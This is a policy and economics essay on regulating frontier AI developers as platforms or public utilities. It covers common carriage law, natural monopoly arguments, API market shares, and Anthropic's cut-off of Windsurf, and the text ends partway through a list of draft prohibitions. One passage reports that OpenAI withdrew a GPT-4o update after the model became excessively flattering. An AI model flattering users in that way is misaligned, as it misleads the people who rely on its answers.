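# Regulating frontier AI developers as platforms or as public utilities

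## What platform law and utility law require

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable current AI models. Their products use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, lawmakers, scholars and the companies themselves have debated which existing body of law, if any, fits this business. One candidate is platform regulation, which covers online intermediaries such as social networks and app stores. The other is public utility regulation, which covers essential services with weak competition, such as railroads, electricity and the telephone.

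If the law treated a frontier AI developer like a social network, the developer might not be liable when someone uses its model to do harm. Under the rules for railroads, it might have to sell its model to competitors at a price that a commission approves. Most of the debate is in the United States, which has regulated privately owned utilities since the nineteenth century. The European Union has gone furthest in regulating platforms.

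### The four layers of AI supply

Sitaraman (2023), a law professor at Vanderbilt University, divides the supply of AI into four layers in *Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman*, which he gave to a US Senate forum. The bottom layer is chips, where a few firms dominate design and manufacture. Cloud computing companies put the chips in data centers and rent out the processing power. Models run on that power, and applications, the products that the public sees, run on the models. The cloud layer is also concentrated. Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at roughly two thirds.

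A frontier developer sells at two of these layers. OpenAI and Anthropic offer finished applications, ChatGPT and Claude. Both also sell access to the underlying models through an API (application programming interface), which other companies pay to use so that their software can send requests to the model and receive answers. Google does the same, and it also designs chips and runs a cloud.

A start-up with a contract-drafting tool may buy its most important input, an AI model, from a company whose own chatbot drafts contracts. Sitaraman warned that such a developer could charge outside customers more than it charges itself, shut them out, or copy what they build. He based these 2023 predictions on how oligopolies generally behave, and cited no model developer that had done any of these things. Open-weight models reduce the developer's control because customers can download the learned parameters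 and run the model without the developer's continuing permission.

### Which businesses became utilities

Utility law grew out of common carriage, which English judges developed in the seventeenth century, mainly to protect people who depended on a particular business. A common carrier must serve everyone on reasonable terms. The US Supreme Court extended the idea well beyond transport in Munn v. Illinois (1877). Much of the western states' grain passed through Chicago elevators on its way east, and the elevators' owners agreed among themselves on prices each year. Illinois capped those prices, and the Court upheld the cap, reasoning that owners who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of it.

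The decision left unclear which businesses it covered, because almost any large business serves the public in some way. *The Public Law of Public Utilities* (Macey and Richardson, 2025) traces the sixty-year fight over that question. Felix Frankfurter, who taught the subject at Harvard before he became a Supreme Court justice, told his students that it came down to which businesses the law should recognize as public and how much it should control them. Judges who disliked regulation limited the category to trades that the common law had already regulated and firms with a special privilege from the state. Reformers thought that legislatures should decide, and by the end of the 1930s they had won.

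Congress could therefore regulate AI developers as utilities by passing a statute, without having to persuade a court that a model resembles a traditionally regulated business such as a grain elevator. Some constitutional limits would remain. Macey and Richardson point out that utilities keep an unusual right to challenge regulation under the due process clause, so a developer could still go to court over a price it thought ruinously low.

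*AI as a Public Utility*, an October 2026 primer by Sitaraman, begins with the range of businesses that platform and utility law has covered, including railroads, airlines, pipelines, electricity, the post, the telephone, broadcasting, banking, wharves, slaughterhouses and the blacksmiths who shod horses. Lawmakers and judges identified these businesses by analogy, without a checklist, and Sitaraman compares the result to a family resemblance. A legislature would look for the features that these businesses tend to share. They are usually inputs to many other activities. They tend to be services, which customers cannot store or trade as they could goods, and this gives the provider power over them. Something also usually limits competition, such as natural monopoly (a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more could), network effects, the difficulty of switching to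 another supplier, or a need for rival firms to connect to each other.

Few would dispute that API access to a frontier model has the first two traits. An open-weight model has the second only in part, because the customer gets a file it can keep. It is much harder to say whether anything lasting limits competition among model developers, and most of the disagreement over whether to call them utilities stems from that question.

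A definition based on family resemblance can also cover too much. The textbook *Networks, Platforms, and Utilities* (Ricks, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes the field as essential, general-purpose services that customers receive more or less continuously. The legal scholars Josh Macey and Genevieve Lakier have objected that this definition has little analytical use. Their objection is understandable, since office software would arguably qualify. Many economists prefer a narrower test. *EU Big Tech Laws* (de Streel, 2026) explains that they would keep utility law for natural monopolies and oligopolies in which the market alone serves consumers badly.

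Sitaraman's category is broad because he finds many aims in the law. Legislatures wanted to prevent monopoly abuse, but they also wanted to get networks built across the whole country, keep service reliable, prevent competition so fierce that it ruined investors, and give everyone access. Several of these aims help the regulated company, which explains why some writers describe utility law as a way to restrain monopolies and others as a way to benefit them. This ambiguity is old. *American Antimonopoly and the Rise of Regulated Industries Law* (Novak, 2023) quotes the economist Henry Carter Adams, who prepared statistics for the first federal railroad regulator. Adams thought the country had to choose between an irresponsible monopoly and "a monopoly established by law and managed in the interests of the public."

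### The tools of utility law

Legislatures used different combinations of tools for different utilities. According to de Streel's summary, Ricks and colleagues sort these tools into rules on access, rules on price and profit, and rules on industry structure. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, for example, required railroads to charge reasonable rates and publish them, banned secret discounts for favored shippers, and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to hear complaints.

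The duty to serve is the oldest of the access rules. A railroad could not refuse a farmer's freight because it disliked the farmer or favored his rival. A developer under the same duty would have to sell API access to any customer willing to pay and follow reasonable terms.

A neutrality rule forbids unreasonable discrimination between similarly situated customers in access, price or quality. The ban on secret discounts in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 is an example. Such a rule is hard to apply to a frontier developer's own application. If ChatGPT gets a new model months before outside companies do, a regulator would have to decide whether ChatGPT and those companies are similarly situated.

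Interconnection rules make rival networks work together. Sitaraman's example is the rule that telephone companies must let departing customers keep their numbers, which removed one of the main nuisances of switching. Universal service rules are meant to reach customers whom the market would leave out. For much of the twentieth century, American telephone regulators let companies charge city customers more than cost so that rural customers could pay less.

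Price control was the issue in Munn. Its fullest form is cost-of-service regulation, in which a commission sets prices to cover the company's approved costs plus an allowed return on its capital, as state commissions have long done for electricity. Congress did not give the Interstate Commerce Commission power to set even maximum railroad rates until 1906. Sitaraman argues that access rules need to be paired with some rule on price, since a company that must sell to everyone can still set a price nobody can pay. That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who wants open access to AI models without the work of supervising their prices.

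Structural separation keeps a company at one level of a supply chain from owning businesses at another. The best-known case is the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which split commercial banking from investment banking. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports on a December 2026 plan to apply this model to AI. Neutrality rules require a regulator to watch how a company treats its rivals, while separation removes the company's reason to treat them badly. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) found that past separations also served other goals, including system resilience, media diversity and ease of administration.

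Licensing is the requirement closest to what people now call AI safety. From 1927, American broadcasters needed a license from the Federal Radio Commission. Sitaraman gives three reasons for such limits on entry: they let a regulator check that a company can operate safely, they protect heavy investment from wasteful competition, and they protect universal service from rivals who would take only the profitable customers. He suggested that an AI license could depend on the model's risks to health and safety, and that cloud and model companies might have to know who their customers are, as banks do.

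### Immunity in the United States, duties in Europe

Platform law is much younger than utility law, and its American and European versions take different approaches. The core of the American version is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, which shields online services from most liability for what their users post. A social network is generally not liable for a libel posted by a user, and it can still remove any post it chooses.

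The European Union gave hosts a similar but more conditional exemption in 2000, and has kept it while adding duties through two statutes in 2022. The Digital Markets Act regulates gatekeepers, which are companies that the European Commission has designated as controlling an important route between businesses and users. For example, it forbids them to rank their own services above those of rivals. The Digital Services Act covers online intermediaries of every size and places the strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union. Those companies must assess each year the risks their services create for fundamental rights, public debate and users' wellbeing, and act to reduce them. De Streel interprets these duties as imposed in exchange for keeping the exemption.

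Calling an AI developer a platform could mean opposite things, because an American company might use the word to ask for protection from lawsuits, while a European official might use it to propose obligations.

### Where the labels overlap

Neither European statute mentions public utilities, nor do the Commission's impact assessments. De Streel nonetheless concludes that the two laws may be an emerging form of utility regulation, and he draws close parallels. The ban on self-preferencing works as a neutrality rule. Gatekeepers must let rival messaging services connect to their own, much as telephone companies must connect to each other's networks. Users can take their data elsewhere, as telephone customers can take their numbers. However, European platform law largely lacks two of the heavier tools of utility regulation. It contains little direct price control, and the Commission can consider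 a breakup only after repeated violations.

Part of the explanation is that utility law has changed. Older utility regulation assumed a monopoly and tried to control its conduct. De Streel, drawing on the legal scholars Joseph Kearney and Thomas Merrill, describes a shift in the late 1970s toward opening an industry's bottlenecks so that new companies could enter. These newer rules closely resemble platform law, so people who disagree about whether a company is a utility can still support the same rule for it. Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, opposes traditional utility regulation for the big technology companies but recommends that some of them share data and make their services work with those of rivals.

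Other writers extend the utility category to platforms. Rahman and Teachout (2020), in *From Private Bads to Public Goods*, argue that Facebook, Google and Amazon should come under utility regulation. Bryson answers yes to the question in her title, *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, and does not distinguish AI companies from digital platforms. Sitaraman groups platforms and utilities in a single field under the name "networks, platforms, and utilities."

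The word "platform" has three meanings in these debates. It can mean a host, which carries what other people say and has immunity for doing so; a gatekeeper, which stands between businesses and their customers and owes duties to both; or a general-purpose technology on which others build products, such as an operating system. A frontier developer that sells API access is plainly a platform in the third sense, but that alone has no legal consequence. It is doubtful that the developer is a host, because its model composes answers rather than simply passing on what users have posted. Whether it is a gatekeeper depends on how many businesses reach their customers through it and how easily they could switch to an alternative.

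A company that receives legal immunity may also face utility duties. In a 2021 opinion in a case about Twitter, Justice Clarence Thomas listed the usual grounds for treating a company as a common carrier, including market power, an offer of service to the public at large, and a special government benefit such as legal immunity. On that reasoning, giving an AI developer a platform's protection from lawsuits would strengthen the case for requiring it to serve the public, as railroads must.

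### Which part of the business would be the utility

Anyone who accepts the utility label still has to say which part of the AI industry it covers. Sitaraman's 2023 proposals were firmest about the cloud. He wrote that cloud providers should serve all customers at uniform public prices, and that lawmakers might separate them from the layers above. He said only that similar access rules could apply to models and APIs. Ali also sees the cloud as the more immediate economic concern. If they are right, the most urgent utility regulation would fall on Amazon, Microsoft and Google as providers of computing power, and would affect OpenAI and Anthropic mainly as customers.

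Cohen (2026), in *Public Utility for What?*, examines a different part of the supply chain, the datasets used to train models. She finds that people use "public utility" for a kind of resource, a kind of regulation, and the whole arrangement by which a government gets private companies to supply infrastructure. The vagueness matters to her because each meaning leads to different rules, and because all of them focus on who can use the finished service. An electrical grid, for example, may be a natural monopoly, but it can carry power from coal, wind or uranium. By her account, utility law left the choice of energy source largely to the companies, and limiting the pollution required environmental statutes such as the Clean Air Act.

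Cohen's argument applies fairly directly to AI. A rule that opened an API to every customer on equal terms would not change the model's training data, which might include material that websites had designed to hold attention and sell advertising. Cohen supports wider access to computing power but objects that it does not improve the quality of the data. She would also require disclosure about datasets and limit some kinds of behavioral and promotional data.

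This is a fair criticism of the duty to serve, neutrality rules and price control, all of which take the product as given. It applies less to licensing, because a regulator that can refuse a license on safety grounds can ask how the company built the model, including what data it used. But such a license draws at least as much on the regulation of drugs or aircraft as on that of railroads.

### Four questions

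The labels "platform" and "public utility" overlap so much that it is easier to compare the two bodies of law by how they treat liability, access, price and safety. The table gives the usual rules, each of which has exceptions.

| | Platform law, United States | Platform law, European Union | Utility law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Hosts have broad immunity for users' content | Hosts have an exemption if they act once they know of illegal content | No general immunity; some disputes must go to the regulator before a court |
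| Access | The company chooses its users | Gatekeepers must open certain services to businesses and rivals | The company must serve all comers on reasonable terms |
| Price | The company decides | The company mostly decides | A regulator may review or set prices |
| Safety | Few general duties | The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks | Conditions in licenses and standards of service |

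Each row raises a practical question for a frontier developer. When a model contributes to harm, is the developer liable, or the business that built the application, or the user, or nobody? Who gets access to the model, and may the developer refuse a competitor or a customer it considers dangerous? What price must it charge, and does anyone outside the company have a say? What safety duties does it have before and after it releases a model?

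## Whether AI models are a natural monopoly

Congress could regulate AI developers as utilities without proving anything about their costs. But economists usually want to know why competition would fail before they recommend price controls or an exclusive license, and the standard reason is natural monopoly. In a natural monopoly, competition wastes money while it lasts and tends to end with one surviving firm that can overcharge. Scholars disagree about whether the market for foundation models is a natural monopoly.

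### The cost of a second supplier

Economists define natural monopoly through subadditive cost. Write C(Q) for the lowest cost at which one company can produce a quantity Q. Cost is subadditive when one company can produce the whole output for less than two companies that divide it between them:

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

As an invented example, suppose that training a leading model costs $5 billion and answering all customers' requests costs $10 billion, however many developers share the work. One developer can then supply the market for $15 billion. If a second developer also pays for a full training run, the total rises to $20 billion, a third more. But if the second developer can train a nearly equal model for $0.5 billion, the total is $15.5 billion, only about 3% more.

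The inequality holds in both cases, so both markets are natural monopolies by the strict definition. Yet few people would give up competition to save 3%, since a rival could easily force prices down by more than that. In practice, the case for a single supplier depends on how large the duplicated cost is relative to the total. If training costs F and serving customers costs V, a second full training run raises total cost by a fraction F/(F + V). Growth in demand raises V, which shrinks this fraction and weakens the case. If serving cost $95 billion in the example, a second $5 billion run would add only 5%.

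The example also assumes that a company can keep adding customers at the same cost per answer. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a ping-pong ball factory to show how this assumption can fail. Once the factory reaches capacity, a competitor may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first owner could. A developer that runs short of chips may be in a similar position.

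### The case that the market will concentrate

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) make the fullest legal argument on the other side in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. A developer pays for the chips, electricity and engineers needed to train a model before it makes a sale, and each extra answer then costs little. Its average cost per answer falls as it gains customers, so a newcomer with few customers starts at a disadvantage. Narechania and Sitaraman infer that many fields may have room for only one or a few foundation models.

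Training data is one scarce input. Much of the text on the internet is free to download, but developers have to clean and label it, and some websites, such as Reddit, have begun to charge for theirs. Other data is private. Google paid $2.1 billion for Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, partly to get health data. A large company that holds such data can train on material that a start-up cannot buy.

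Users' requests and reactions also give the developer fresh training data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Narechania and Sitaraman think this could give the first successful product in a market a lead that no competitor can close. This network effect is indirect, since a ChatGPT user can benefit from a neighbor signing up only if the model later improves as a result.

Finally, they look at the layers beneath the models. Nvidia had 80% to 95% of the AI processor market in the estimates they cite, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Google works at all four layers of the supply chain and holds vast amounts of data. A new model developer may have to buy computing power from a company that sells a competing model. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi see the same risk of companies extending their power from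 one layer to another, but also list factors that could prevent it.

Some of the article's own figures weaken the first step of its argument. Meta used about $25 million worth of chips to train one of its early Llama models, while one estimate put the cost of equipping Google to answer its search queries with a chatbot at $80 billion. If serving customers costs so much more than training, little is wasted, relatively, when several companies each train their own model. The expense of serving millions of people still favors rich companies, as Narechania and Sitaraman observe, but that barrier is different from the one in the textbook definition.

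A year earlier, in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, the economists Vipra and Korinek (2023) had found a tendency toward natural monopoly only among the most capable models, and they expected intense competition among the rest. They pointed to economies of scope as well as scale, because a developer can sell the same model for planning holidays and for checking computer code. They wrote that a single producer would in principle be the most efficient arrangement but would have great market power. They also thought the market might grow large enough to support several producers.

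They advised keeping the market open to new companies while holding the most capable models to standards of safety, reliability and equal access. They saw safety risks with or without competition. Competing developers might release models prematurely to keep up with each other, while a dominant developer might use its profits to build dangerous capabilities faster.

Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024), of the policy research organization RAND, set out a formal test in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*. They described how companies produce foundation models, adapted general criteria for a natural monopoly to that process, and applied them to the market of the time. Goldstein and Salib group the study with the warnings about monopoly and object that all of this work came before both the cheap open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and a new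 way of training models to reason.

### Rules in advance or lawsuits afterwards

Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance over antitrust suits, and most of their reasons would hold even if AI were not a natural monopoly. American courts have made several relevant kinds of suit hard to win. For example, a company accused of selling below cost to drive out rivals is liable only if the plaintiff can show that the company was likely to recover its losses later. A start-up suing OpenAI or Google might therefore have to prove that the company would profit from a monopoly it did not yet have.

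A developer might instead charge other businesses a high price for its API while selling its own application cheaply. In a 2009 case about AT&T's internet service, the Supreme Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to sell to its rivals has no duty to offer them wholesale terms that let them compete. A start-up also cannot count on the argument that a model is an "essential facility" that its owner must share, because the Court declined in 2004 to adopt or reject that doctrine.

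Lawsuits are also slow, and each one binds only the company sued. A business that depends on a developer's model may hesitate to sue the developer. Meanwhile, the industry gains the political strength to resist regulation. This last problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators at first know too little about a technology to control it well, and by the time they know enough, it is too entrenched to control easily.

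The account of the case law is persuasive, but it less clearly justifies acting now, because regulation can become entrenched too. Regulation often outlives the natural monopoly that justified it, which an economics textbook quoted by Goldstein and Salib calls a serious deficiency. Trucks began to erode the railroads' cost advantage in the 1920s, but Congress did not free most railroad rates until 1980.

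### How cheaply a follower can catch up

Goldstein and Salib mainly reply that the cost of building the best model is a poor guide to the cost of competing with it. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a better model than GPT-4, for just over $5 million. OpenAI's best model was slightly ahead of V3 by then, but anyone could download V3. A leading developer can therefore charge a monopoly price only for capabilities that free models lack.

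They give two reasons why following is cheap. One is progress in training methods. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves about every eight months. But this rate alone doesn't make it cheap to follow quickly, because it cuts the cost by only about 23% after three months and about 40% after six. A tenfold reduction, as in the invented example above, would take more than two years.

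Most of the saving must therefore have another source. Goldstein and Salib's other reason is the scaling law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), under which a model's prediction error falls slowly as its developer uses more computing power. Kaplan and colleagues estimated in that paper that the error is proportional to computing power raised to roughly the power −0.05, so a developer that uses a tenth of the computing power has an error only about 12% higher. The effect on customers is uncertain, since a small difference in average error could matter a great deal in a long and difficult task.

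Trailing developers also learn from leading ones. Stanford researchers trained a small model, Alpaca, on ChatGPT's answers, and at first it seemed to perform almost as well as much larger models. Later research that Vipra and Korinek cite found that such imitations lacked the breadth and depth of the leading models. Published methods help more, but companies can stop publishing them. DeepSeek described how it trained V3, while OpenAI had withheld even the size of GPT-4.

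The $5 million figure is disputed because it leaves out the research that made the cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's method without paying for its discovery. This is a fair defense of comparing the two training runs, but it does not show that a company could keep following the frontier for $5 million per generation, since each new generation requires more research from someone.

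The same omission affects Goldstein and Salib's argument that training costs are small relative to the market. They compare a speculative figure of $1 billion for training GPT-5 with roughly $5 billion for serving ChatGPT's users, and note that OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. On those numbers, a second full training run would add about 17% to the total cost. But Vipra and Korinek point out that published training costs usually exclude the trial runs before the final one. Goldstein and Salib also acknowledge that the leading developers lose money, which they attribute mainly to research and growth. If a developer must keep spending at that rate to stay near the front, much of that spending is a fixed cost of competing, and the true percentage could be much higher.

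The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects Scaling and Market Structure in Artificial Intelligence*, a post on Korinek and Vipra's later research, reports that the computing power used for frontier models has grown about 4.1-fold a year for 15 years. A halving every eight months cuts the cost of a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Last year's leading model can therefore become much cheaper to reproduce while this year's becomes more expensive to build. This fits Vipra and Korinek's description of a concentrated frontier with a competitive market behind it. Goldstein and Salib describe much the same structure, and the two pairs differ mostly over how much a lead of a few months is worth.

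### User data and reinforcement learning

The argument from user data has held up less well. Vipra and Korinek considered network effects relatively minor in 2023. Goldstein and Salib argue that they matter even less now, because developers have changed how they improve their models. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the patterns that led to correct ones. The developer needs good problems and simulated environments, and millions of users' conversations add little.

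Too much user feedback can do harm. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib connect this fault with training on users' preferences.

Narechania and Sitaraman, by contrast, had named reinforcement learning as one of the methods that could strengthen the first company's advantage in a market. They meant systems that learn from how customers use them, whereas Goldstein and Salib mean systems that learn from prepared problems. Developers can train models in both ways. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could matter again for work that a computer cannot easily simulate, such as an electrician's job, which a model could learn by directing a person over video.

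The shift to reinforcement learning has a cost that Goldstein and Salib do not dwell on. A developer has to pay engineers to build the simulated environments before it earns anything from them, and it can spread that expense over all its customers. Reinforcement learning may therefore weaken the network effect while adding to the fixed costs that the natural monopoly argument started from.

### Profit as a reward for innovation

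Lastly, Goldstein and Salib argue that even if the market did concentrate, a short period of high profits could reward AI developers for innovating, much as a patent rewards an inventor with a temporary monopoly. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for their theory of growth through innovation. Companies need enough competition to push them to innovate and enough profit to make innovation worthwhile. About four developers are at the frontier, with cheap models close behind, and Goldstein and Salib suggest that this level of concentration might be nearly ideal.

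This is plausible, but the argument includes no measurement that would place the AI industry near the best point. The argument is also in tension with the case for cheap followers. The faster others can copy a model, the less time its developer has to earn the reward, and a three-month lead might be too short to pay for a very expensive training run. Followers who depend on the leaders' research would then suffer too.

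They conclude that governments should do nothing about market power for now, and they consider price controls especially harmful. But they treat utility regulation as managing one protected monopolist, while Narechania and Sitaraman also propose structural separation, equal access and interoperability, which are meant to let more companies compete. The value of innovation is not necessarily a reason to reject those rules, and it might be a reason to adopt some of them if a developer were blocking new applications.

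### Sales, prices and the open-weight lag

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that OpenAI's share of business spending on model APIs fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025. By its estimates, Anthropic's share rose from 12% to 40% over the same period, and Google's rose from 7% to 21%. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result.

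The market leader in the API business lost nearly half its share in two years, which does not look like a natural monopoly. Still, the three companies' combined share rose from 69% to 88%. Regulators often measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares, and the 2025 shares of these three alone give 2,770. The 2023 federal merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The leader can therefore change, but so far a few sellers have held most of the market.

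The change of leader is also only limited evidence that customers can switch easily. In a market growing this quickly, shares can move because new customers choose a different supplier, even if existing customers stay with theirs. A regulator would want to know how many businesses had moved a working product from one model to another, and what it cost them.

Open-weight models are closer to the frontier than the earlier warnings assumed. Goldstein and Salib put the lag at about six months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, calculated the lag from benchmark scores published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo,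 was about six months behind. The lag depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

These results favor Goldstein and Salib. Open models have not quickly fallen behind those of the integrated technology companies, as Narechania and Sitaraman had predicted they might. Their other doubts about open models remain. A business that downloads a model still needs chips or a cloud provider to run it, and a license can restrict its use. Meta, for example, required companies with more than 700 million users to ask permission before using Llama 3.1. Large companies can also release a model to strengthen their own position, as Google did with its Android phone software. In Menlo's figures, all suppliers outside the top three, including open-weight models, shared only 12% of API spending in 2025.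 That measure leaves out businesses that run a downloaded model on their own machines, but it suggests that a good free model does not automatically win paying customers.

Goldstein and Salib compare the prices of two OpenAI models from 2025. OpenAI initially charged $10 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) for o3, and later $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5. The price of output fell less, from $40 to $10. Customers benefited, but falling prices do not prove that a market is competitive, because even a monopolist may cut prices when its costs fall. Vipra and Korinek worried instead that developers might be selling below cost to win customers and would raise prices later. Profit margins would be better evidence than list prices of whether the market is competitive and whether developers are selling below cost.

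Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* argues that, several years into the boom, lasting market power and proven harm to competition are still hard to find. The evidence about models supports this, but it does not settle the question for the whole supply chain. Goldstein and Salib deliberately exclude vertical integration from their analysis and agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated. They also note that a company's move into another layer can increase competition, as when Google began to make chips that compete with Nvidia's.

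### Whether a utility has to be a natural monopoly

A purely cost-based test was never very good at picking out utilities. McNish, in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, observes that almost all software would pass it, since software is expensive to write and nearly free to copy. Yet nobody wants a regulated monopoly in video games, because players want different games. He would regulate an asset or service as a natural monopoly only if it met all five of these conditions:

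- Its economies of scale never run out, or it has network effects that customers cannot escape by using several suppliers or services that work together.
- Competing versions of it differ little.
- Its owner could separate it from the competitive parts of the business.
- It has looked like a natural monopoly for long enough to make the diagnosis reliable.
- Regulation would serve a compelling social purpose, for which lower prices alone would rarely be enough.

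McNish wrote the test with the large internet companies in mind and does not apply it to AI models. Frontier models would probably fail it today, although they may have large economies of scale, the API already offers a way to separate a model from the applications built on it, and a social purpose would not be hard to find. Customers see differences between models, which Goldstein and Salib count as another obstacle to monopoly. One person may prefer Claude for writing code and another ChatGPT for mathematics, and some pay for both. No developer has kept the lead long enough to satisfy the fourth condition. If models became interchangeable and one company stayed ahead for many years, frontier models could pass the test.

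McNish's test is strict because his remedy is heavy: a specialist commission would set the terms on which competitors use the asset. Other writers start from customers' dependence. K. Sabeel Rahman, whom McNish cites, would ask about a service's scale, how necessary it is, and how vulnerable its users are. Sitaraman counts some businesses with several competitors, such as airlines and banks, as utilities, and he and Narechania note that legislatures have long applied utility rules to oligopolies and to industries with network effects. On this wider view, shifting market shares among three developers would not rule out regulation.

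History supports the wider view, but that view does not justify every tool of utility law equally. An exclusive license, or a price that covers one company's approved costs, makes most sense where a second supplier would be wasteful, and the evidence that this is true of AI models is weak. A neutrality rule instead requires evidence that customers depend on a supplier and that the supplier has reason to treat some of them unfairly, which can happen even in a market with several sellers. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in 2023, it gave early access to selected companies, including Stripe, a payments company in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested. Vipra and Korinek thought such arrangements called for careful oversight, because early access can give a company a head start even when its competitors could buy a model elsewhere.

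## Anthropic's cut-off of Windsurf and the proposal for AI neutrality

Giving one business early access, as OpenAI did with Stripe, puts others at a disadvantage but takes nothing away from them. In June 2025 Anthropic went further and withdrew most of its direct service from a paying customer, the coding company Windsurf. In January 2026 two researchers at Vanderbilt and Yale published a draft law on AI neutrality, with the episode as their main example.

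### How Windsurf lost Claude

Windsurf makes a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on request. According to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), the company began in 2021 with a tool for running chips more efficiently, switched to coding software the next year, and had annualized revenue of $100 million by April 2025. Its users could choose among several developers' models, but the default was based on Claude. Anthropic was therefore both a crucial supplier to Windsurf and a competitor, since it sells its own coding agent, Claude Code.

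In early May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. The American Bazaar reported that when Anthropic released Claude 4 later that month, the competing tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to get direct access while Windsurf did not. Anthropic then gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would lose nearly all its direct capacity for three older Claude models.

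Windsurf said in its announcement, still online as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), that it had always been willing to pay, and that the other firms it could buy Claude from did not have enough capacity at such short notice. It ended direct access for free users and cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Users with their own Anthropic accounts could still connect Claude to Windsurf. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) call the episode a "kill switch" in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. That term is somewhat too strong given the remaining access, although some frustrated users did leave for competitors.

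An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company was prioritizing capacity for "sustainable partnerships." Two days after the notice, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan called it "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (Zeff, 2025, *Anthropic co-founder on cutting access to Windsurf*). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power, which new Amazon infrastructure would ease, but according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), he confirmed that the takeover reports were the main reason for the cut-off.

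OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and other leaders. Within days Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the rest of the company. In *Cognition’s acquisition of Windsurf*, Wu (2025) told Cognition's staff that Windsurf had "full access to the latest Claude models," more than 350 business customers and $82 million in annualized revenue. This revenue figure is lower than the $100 million reported in April, but the two may not measure the same thing, so the difference is weak evidence of what the cut-off cost Windsurf.

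All of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4 by July 16, about six weeks after the cut-off. The timing fits Kaplan's account, since Anthropic found the capacity once OpenAI was no longer involved, although the new Amazon infrastructure may have helped.

### xAI loses Claude inside Cursor

VentureBeat reported that in January 2026 engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could no longer use Claude in Cursor. An xAI co-founder told colleagues that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was applying a new policy to all its major competitors. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products or train competing models. In August 2025, Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API over similar concerns, after OpenAI reportedly used Claude as a benchmark for its own models.

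Ramzanali and Rajan consider the xAI case an abuse of a gatekeeper's position, because Anthropic blocked a customer of its own customer, Cursor. It seems a weaker example than Windsurf, because Cursor kept access to Claude for its other customers and xAI was developing a direct substitute for Claude. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes such refusals as common at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A law that banned them would change normal practice among frontier developers, whereas Windsurf's supporters could argue that Anthropic had treated one application company worse than similar companies.

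### The Vanderbilt draft

Ramzanali and Rajan's main clause would prohibit "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers. The ban would cover prices, speed, usage limits, reliability and access to new versions of a model. It would apply even when the developer owns, invests in or partners with one of the customers, or when a customer has invested in the developer. Claude Code would therefore count as a customer of Anthropic, and a regulator could compare how Anthropic treats Claude Code and Cursor.

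The draft takes most of its wording from section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934, which governs telephone companies, with two important changes. Section 202 bans unreasonable discrimination in connection with a "like communication service," so the comparison starts with the service. The draft compares customers instead, which gives a developer more room to argue that two buyers of an identical service are different. The draft also omits section 202's separate ban on putting anyone at an undue disadvantage, which might have been the simplest clause for Windsurf to invoke.

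The draft is a neutrality rule and also omits the duties in section 201, which require carriers to serve on reasonable request and at reasonable rates. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* accordingly describes the idea as "relatively light-touch."

A second clause lists specific prohibitions. A developer could not

- sell its model in a bundle with a product that the model does not need,
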